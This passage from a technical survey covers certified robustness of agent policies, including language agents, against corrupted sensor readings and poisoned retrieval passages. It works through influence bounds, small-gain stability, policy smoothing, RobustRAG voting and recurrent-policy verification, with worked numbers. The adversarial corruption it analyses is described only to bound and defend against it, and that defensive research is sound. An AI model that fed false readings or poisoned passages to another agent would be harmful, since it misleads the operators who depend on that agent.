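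| *k*(*d*) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9<sup>*d*</sup> | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| *d*<sup>−1.5</sup> | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1/*d* | 5.2 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| *d*<sup>−0.6</sup> | 14 | 38 | 626 |

With exponential fading, the total never exceeds 9. With a power law, the total stays finite only if the exponent is above 1. Xiang measured exponents of about 0.6 in the deeper layers of trained models. At that exponent, a single bad observation from 1,000 steps ago could shift the action by at most 0.016, but bad observations at every step since then could shift it by 38, and this total would keep growing without limit if the sensor stayed faulty.

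This is only an illustration, because Xiang's exponents are averages, not bounds. The sum may also overestimate the change for attention, because attention weights add up to one. If a head attends equally to all past tokens and every value vector shifts by 1, its output shifts by at most 1, however long the context.

The bound on the shift also depends on how the errors are limited. If the squared errors sum to at most 1 over the whole run, the shift is at most the square root of the sum of *k*(*d*)². This is 2.1 for 0.9<sup>*d*</sup> and 2.4 for *d*<sup>−0.6</sup>, even in an endless run. A single error of 1 reaches this limit, so the bound doesn't cover a run with an error of 1 at every step.

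### One false reading and everything after it

A language agent produces words and tool calls, so we have to measure a shift in its output as a change in probabilities. Suppose that, in every possible context, swapping the valve reading for another one changes the distribution of the agent's entire output *d* steps later by at most *k*(*d*) in total variation.

Now imagine two runs of the pumping station, one with the true reading and one with the false one. Link their random choices so that the two agents do the same thing as often as possible. As long as they have always done the same thing, their contexts differ only in the reading, so the chance that they part at the next step is at most *k*(*d*). The chance that they have parted by step *n* is therefore at most

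$$1-\bigl(1-k(1)\bigr)\bigl(1-k(2)\bigr)\cdots\bigl(1-k(n)\bigr)$$

This also limits how much more likely any outcome, such as starting the pump against a closed valve, can become. The argument covers the text path without analysing it, because it treats the runs as completely different once they diverge.

With a constant *k* of 0.01, the limit is 63% after 100 steps, as in Section 1. If *k*(*d*) is 0.01 × 0.9<sup>*d*</sup>, the limit never exceeds 8.6%, however long the run. If *k*(*d*) is 0.01 × *d*<sup>−0.6</sup>, the limit reaches 31% after 1,000 steps and 99.8% after a million. A summable bound on influence therefore gives a guarantee for the whole trajectory after one false reading. If the sensor is wrong at every step, even the exponential bound allows a more than 90% chance that the runs have diverged after 40 steps.

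The condition is hard to meet. If a step contains 100 written tokens, small changes in each can add up to a change 100 times as large for the step. The condition is even harder to meet for an agent that always picks the most probable token, because its output either stays the same or changes completely, so *k*(*d*) can only be 0 or 1.

### The small-gain condition

For a controller that sets a pump speed, small deviations may be harmless if feedback does not make them grow, so treating every difference as a failure is too strict.

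Let *E* be the largest error in any observation, *U* the largest resulting change in any action, and *Y* the largest resulting change in what the sensors would correctly report. The policy, which is the rule that turns observations into actions, has a gain *K*, the sum of all *k*(*d*). The environment has a gain *G* if changing every action by at most 1 changes the true measurements by at most *G*. Then

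$$U\le K\,(Y+E),\qquad Y\le G\,U$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives *U* ≤ *KGU* + *KE*. If *KG* is less than 1, it follows that

$$U\le\frac{K\,E}{1-K\,G}$$

This is the small-gain condition of control theory. A deviation that goes once around the loop must come back smaller than it was.

For example, if a tank on its own loses a fifth of any deviation in water level at each step, pumping in an extra 1 cm per step raises the level by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5 cm in total, so *G* is 5. A controller that corrects a tenth of the measured deviation has a gain *K* of 0.1, so *KG* is 0.5. If the sensor is never wrong by more than 10 cm, the actions change by at most 2 cm per step and the level by at most 10 cm.

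The true worst case for the level is 3.3 cm. The small-gain argument overestimates it because it leaves out the direction of the correction, which here always pushes the level back. The argument fails for the tank in Section 7, which loses nothing by itself. Constant extra pumping would raise that tank's level forever, so *G* is infinite. Yet with this controller, a sensor error of at most 10 cm moves the level by at most 10 cm, so the small-gain condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

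A policy whose influence fades as *d*<sup>−0.6</sup> eventually violates the condition for any *G* above zero. For example, *K* must stay below 0.2 in the tank that loses a fifth. Even if *k*(*d*) is only 0.001 × *d*<sup>−0.6</sup>, the sum *K* passes 0.2 after about 59,000 steps.

### Fading memory and input-to-state stability

In control theory, a system has fading memory if its output depends only slightly on the remote past as a whole. This is stricter than requiring the influence of each old observation to fade. If an observation *d* steps old can contribute at most 0.9<sup>*d*</sup> to the output, all observations more than 100 steps old together contribute at most about 0.0002. If the limit is *d*<sup>−0.6</sup>, each observation's influence still fades, but those between 101 and 1,000 steps old can together contribute 24, more than the 14 from the newest hundred.

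Input-to-state stability describes how a system responds to both its starting point and later disturbances. The deviation at time *t* must be at most a term that depends on the initial deviation and shrinks to zero, plus a term that depends only on the largest disturbance so far. In the tank that loses a fifth, an initial deviation *x*<sub>0</sub> and sensor errors of at most *E* give

$$|x_t|\le 0.7^{\,t}\,|x_0|+\tfrac13E$$

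so the system is input-to-state stable. The station would then forget one false reading, and a permanently faulty sensor would do only limited damage.

Some recurrent networks have both properties. A basic one updates a hidden state by *h<sub>t</sub>* = tanh(*W<sub>x</sub>x<sub>t</sub>* + *W<sub>h</sub>h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b*), where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the new observation. The tanh function never enlarges a difference. If *W<sub>h</sub>* shrinks every vector to at most 0.9 of its length, an error in the observation from *d* steps ago changes the current state by at most ‖*W<sub>x</sub>*‖ × 0.9<sup>*d*</sup> times the error's size, which is the summable case. Ordinary training does not enforce this limit on *W<sub>h</sub>*.

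For a transformer with a recomputed window, the sum is finite because it has only one term per step in the window. ALiBi also gives a finite sum in the path-counting sketch of Section 8. But with the 12 layers and other values used there, the sum exceeds 10<sup>77</sup>, and no real environment has a gain small enough to compensate.

### Certifying each action

Many certificates show that no action changes at all, so they don't need to add up influence. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces SortRL, a policy network that gives each action a score. No score can change by more than the largest change in any input number. If the best action scores 3.0 and the next one 2.6, input errors below 0.2 can't change the choice, because the scores are 0.4 apart and each moves by less than 0.2.

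If this holds at every state the agent visits, the whole trajectory is safe. But SortRL chooses from the current observation alone, and a single state with a small margin breaks the guarantee. Such states are unavoidable in some tasks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. Its policy is perfect when it knows its position, but an adversary that shifts the perceived position by one cell can make it run into traps repeatedly. A good policy has to act differently in some neighbouring cells, so no certificate can guarantee identical actions everywhere.

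Memory can help. A policy that used its history did better against the same adversary in the grid. Recurrent policies were also more robust in simulated robot tasks, though without any guarantee.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, allow some actions to change. CROP works with policies that estimate the future reward of each action. It averages these estimates over many copies of the observation with random noise of standard deviation *σ*. After rescaling the estimates to lie between 0 and 1, the action is safe against errors of up to

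$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr)$$

Here *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are the rescaled estimates for the best two actions, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.6, the radius is 0.29*σ*. Larger errors might allow the second-best action, still larger ones the third, and so on. CROP then searches all trajectories that an adversary could cause and reports the lowest reward.

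The search requires a deterministic environment and can become very large. With two possible actions at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion trajectories. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by pruning and reusing results. In Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a road, the guaranteed reward often equalled what the agent earned under a real attack. In Pong, a table-tennis game, CROP could guarantee a reward above zero only for small errors.

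CROP also has a method for random environments that needs less computation. It adds noise with standard deviation *σ* during the run. If each observation can be wrong by *ε*, the total error over *H* steps can reach *ε*√*H*. With *ε* = 0.1*σ* and 100 steps, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of rewards without an attack. With 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to the 0.08th percentile.

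### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the result of the whole episode without asking what happens to any single action. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every observation before using it. The adversary can choose each error after seeing everything that has happened so far, but the squares of all errors may add up to at most *B*². If the agent succeeds with probability *p* when nobody interferes, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

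$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\bigr)$$

| Success without attack | *B* = 0.5*σ* | *B* = *σ* | *B* = 2*σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% |

"Success" can be any yes-or-no property of the run, such as never starting the pump against a closed valve.

The guarantee works because the agent's actions depend only on noisy observations. If the noise makes those observations look almost the same with and without the attack, the outcomes must have similar probabilities too. For a single input, this is a standard argument about two normal distributions whose centres are a distance *B* apart. In a long episode, the adversary can adapt later errors to earlier noise, so the distribution under attack is no longer normal. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, adapting gives the adversary no advantage over using the whole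 budget on one number in the first observation.

The proof makes no assumption about how the policy works or how long it remembers. In the experiments, the agent remembered four or five observations, so a corrupted one stayed in memory and kept affecting its choices. The theorem would also cover a transformer that controls a pump from noisy measurements, whatever its context length, and would not require an influence profile. It would also cover notes that the agent writes, because they too depend on the noisy observations.

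Kumar and colleagues tested one-round Pong (about 100 steps), Freeway (250 steps) and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole (200 steps) and driving a car up a hill (999 steps). They estimated performance without an attack from 10,000 episodes, so the certificates hold with 95% confidence. In one-round Pong and pole balancing, when the error budget was large enough, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than what an unprotected agent earned under an actual attack.

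The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The theorem allows for an environment in which one early error ruins everything after it, but an error in one round of Pong hardly affects the next. An attack on every round needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. A proven limit on how long an error's effects last could improve the certificate.

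A steady sensor error uses up the budget in the same way. An error of 0.1*σ* at every step reaches *B* = *σ* after 100 steps and *B* = 3.2*σ* after 1,000. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time without errors, its guaranteed success rate is 91% after 100 steps and 20% after 1,000.

Several papers build on this result. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives tighter bounds, especially for Freeway, and covers attacks on actions. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have larger certified radii. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) replaces the average reward with a measure that accounts for risk, but keeps a limited budget for the whole run.

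### Isolating sources and taking a vote

Noise suits measurements better than text. For text, a program can instead keep a corrupted passage away from the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using passages from a search. The paper's method, RobustRAG, has the model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages and then combines the answers.

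With multiple-choice questions, the answer with the most votes wins. Suppose there are ten passages, each contributing one vote, and an adversary replaces the lowest-ranked one. If the other nine give five votes to one answer, three to another and one to a third, the adversary can at most narrow the result to 5 to 4. The winning answer cannot change if its lead among the clean passages is larger than the number of corrupted passages, regardless of what the corrupted passages contain or where they appear.

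Free-text answers may express the same thing in different words, so RobustRAG can collect keywords from the separate answers, keep those whose count reaches a threshold, and have the model write a final answer from those alone. One corrupted passage can raise a keyword's count by at most 1, so it can only affect whether keywords near the threshold are kept. To compute the certificate, RobustRAG checks every combination of these keywords and takes the worst answer. RobustRAG can also add up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages, and one corrupted passage can change each sum by at most 1.

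The table shows results for two models with 7 billion parameters, with one of ten passages corrupted. Each dataset had 100 questions.

| Questions | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 69–71% |
| Short answers, recent news | 31–38% |
| Short answers, Google queries | 26–36% |

RobustRAG lost little accuracy when no passage was corrupted. On short-answer questions about recent news, Mistral-7B scored 71% with the keyword method and 69% with ordinary retrieval. The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were corrupted. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and left questions that combine facts from several passages to future work.

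An agent could use the same idea for a whole run, although RobustRAG was not built for this. Suppose seven copies of the pumping station's agent each read a separate set of sensors and keep separate notes, and the station carries out the action with the most votes. If at most one copy has received false readings, a lead of three votes guarantees that the same action would have won without them, because one copy switching its vote changes the lead by at most two. As long as every vote has such a lead, the station acts as it would have without the false readings, so the six clean copies also keep receiving the same readings as they would have otherwise.

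The false reading could influence the affected copy forever without changing any action chosen by the vote, so this scheme doesn't need to limit how long that influence lasts. It needs separate sensors for every important fact, copies that make the same choice when given the same input, and seven times as many model calls. If all copies read the only sensor on valve 3, or share one set of notes, a single false statement can change every vote.

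### Certified policies with memory

Most verification of neural-network policies still concerns single decisions. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), methods that verify whole trajectories are much harder to scale, because the set of reachable states grows with time and approximation errors accumulate. These methods often also need a model of the environment.

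When a network has memory, a verifier must also work out which hidden states can occur. If it allows every combination of values within some range, it will find failures in states that no history could produce. One solution, used in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), is to turn the recurrent network into a small finite-state machine and check that machine against a model of the environment. The guarantee then applies to the extracted machine, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state.

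Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how often a policy fails instead of proving that it never does. Their method, RNN-ProVe, records hidden states during training and trains a classifier to recognise which ones can occur in a given situation. It then draws a million random hidden states, keeps those that the classifier accepts and counts how many lead to an unwanted action. They tested it on policies that steered around obstacles and policies that worked with another agent to push a box. The table compares the results with those of a slower verifier based on linear bounds.

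| Task and grid | Hidden units | Slower verifier | RNN-ProVe | Error at most (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.4% in 4 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0 points |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.0% in 18 minutes | 13.4% | 1.1 points |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.8% | 2.6 points |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | 1.2% | 1.8 points |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | 1.7% | 2.1 points |

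RNN-ProVe took less than a tenth of a second per estimate. Without the classifier, the estimated failure rate on the smallest grid was 24%, because most random hidden states could never occur. For the 16 × 16 grid, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%.

These percentages give every hidden state equal weight, even if some occur much more often than others, and an adversary would aim for the worst ones. A corrupted observation might also produce a hidden state that never came up in training, which the classifier could reject as impossible. RNN-ProVe therefore gives a useful estimate of how a policy behaves across its normal histories, but it doesn't bound the effect of a corrupted observation.

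The largest recurrent network in these experiments has 32 hidden units, and the longest run that Kumar and colleagues certified has 999 steps, with a memory of five observations. For transformers, Marzari and colleagues list only a method that bounds single decisions, which they mark as not ready for reinforcement learning. They call verifying transformer policies an open problem, partly because attention is hard to bound and partly because the history varies in length.

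### Agents that write into their own context

Policy smoothing could in theory cover an agent's notes, but only if noise can be added to the agent's observations without making them useless. Suppose the valve reading is 1 for open and 0 for closed. An adversary needs a budget of 1 to change it, so *σ* has to be about 1 for a useful guarantee. An agent that treats anything above 0.5 as open would then misread a correct report 31% of the time. Many independent readings would help, but an agent usually receives a report in words only once. The agent's designers would also need thousands of uncorrupted runs in a realistic simulation to estimate *p*.

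The small-gain condition fails for another reason. It requires a gain below 1, but a claim that the agent copies into its notes comes back at full strength, so the gain is 1. The linked-runs argument avoids this problem, but only by limiting the chance that the agent ever writes anything different because of what it read. An agent that reports what it reads will usually write something different right away.

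Checking claims against a second sensor before they enter the notes, as in Section 9, would break the loop for a single false reading. But the guarantee would then depend on the two sensors not failing together.
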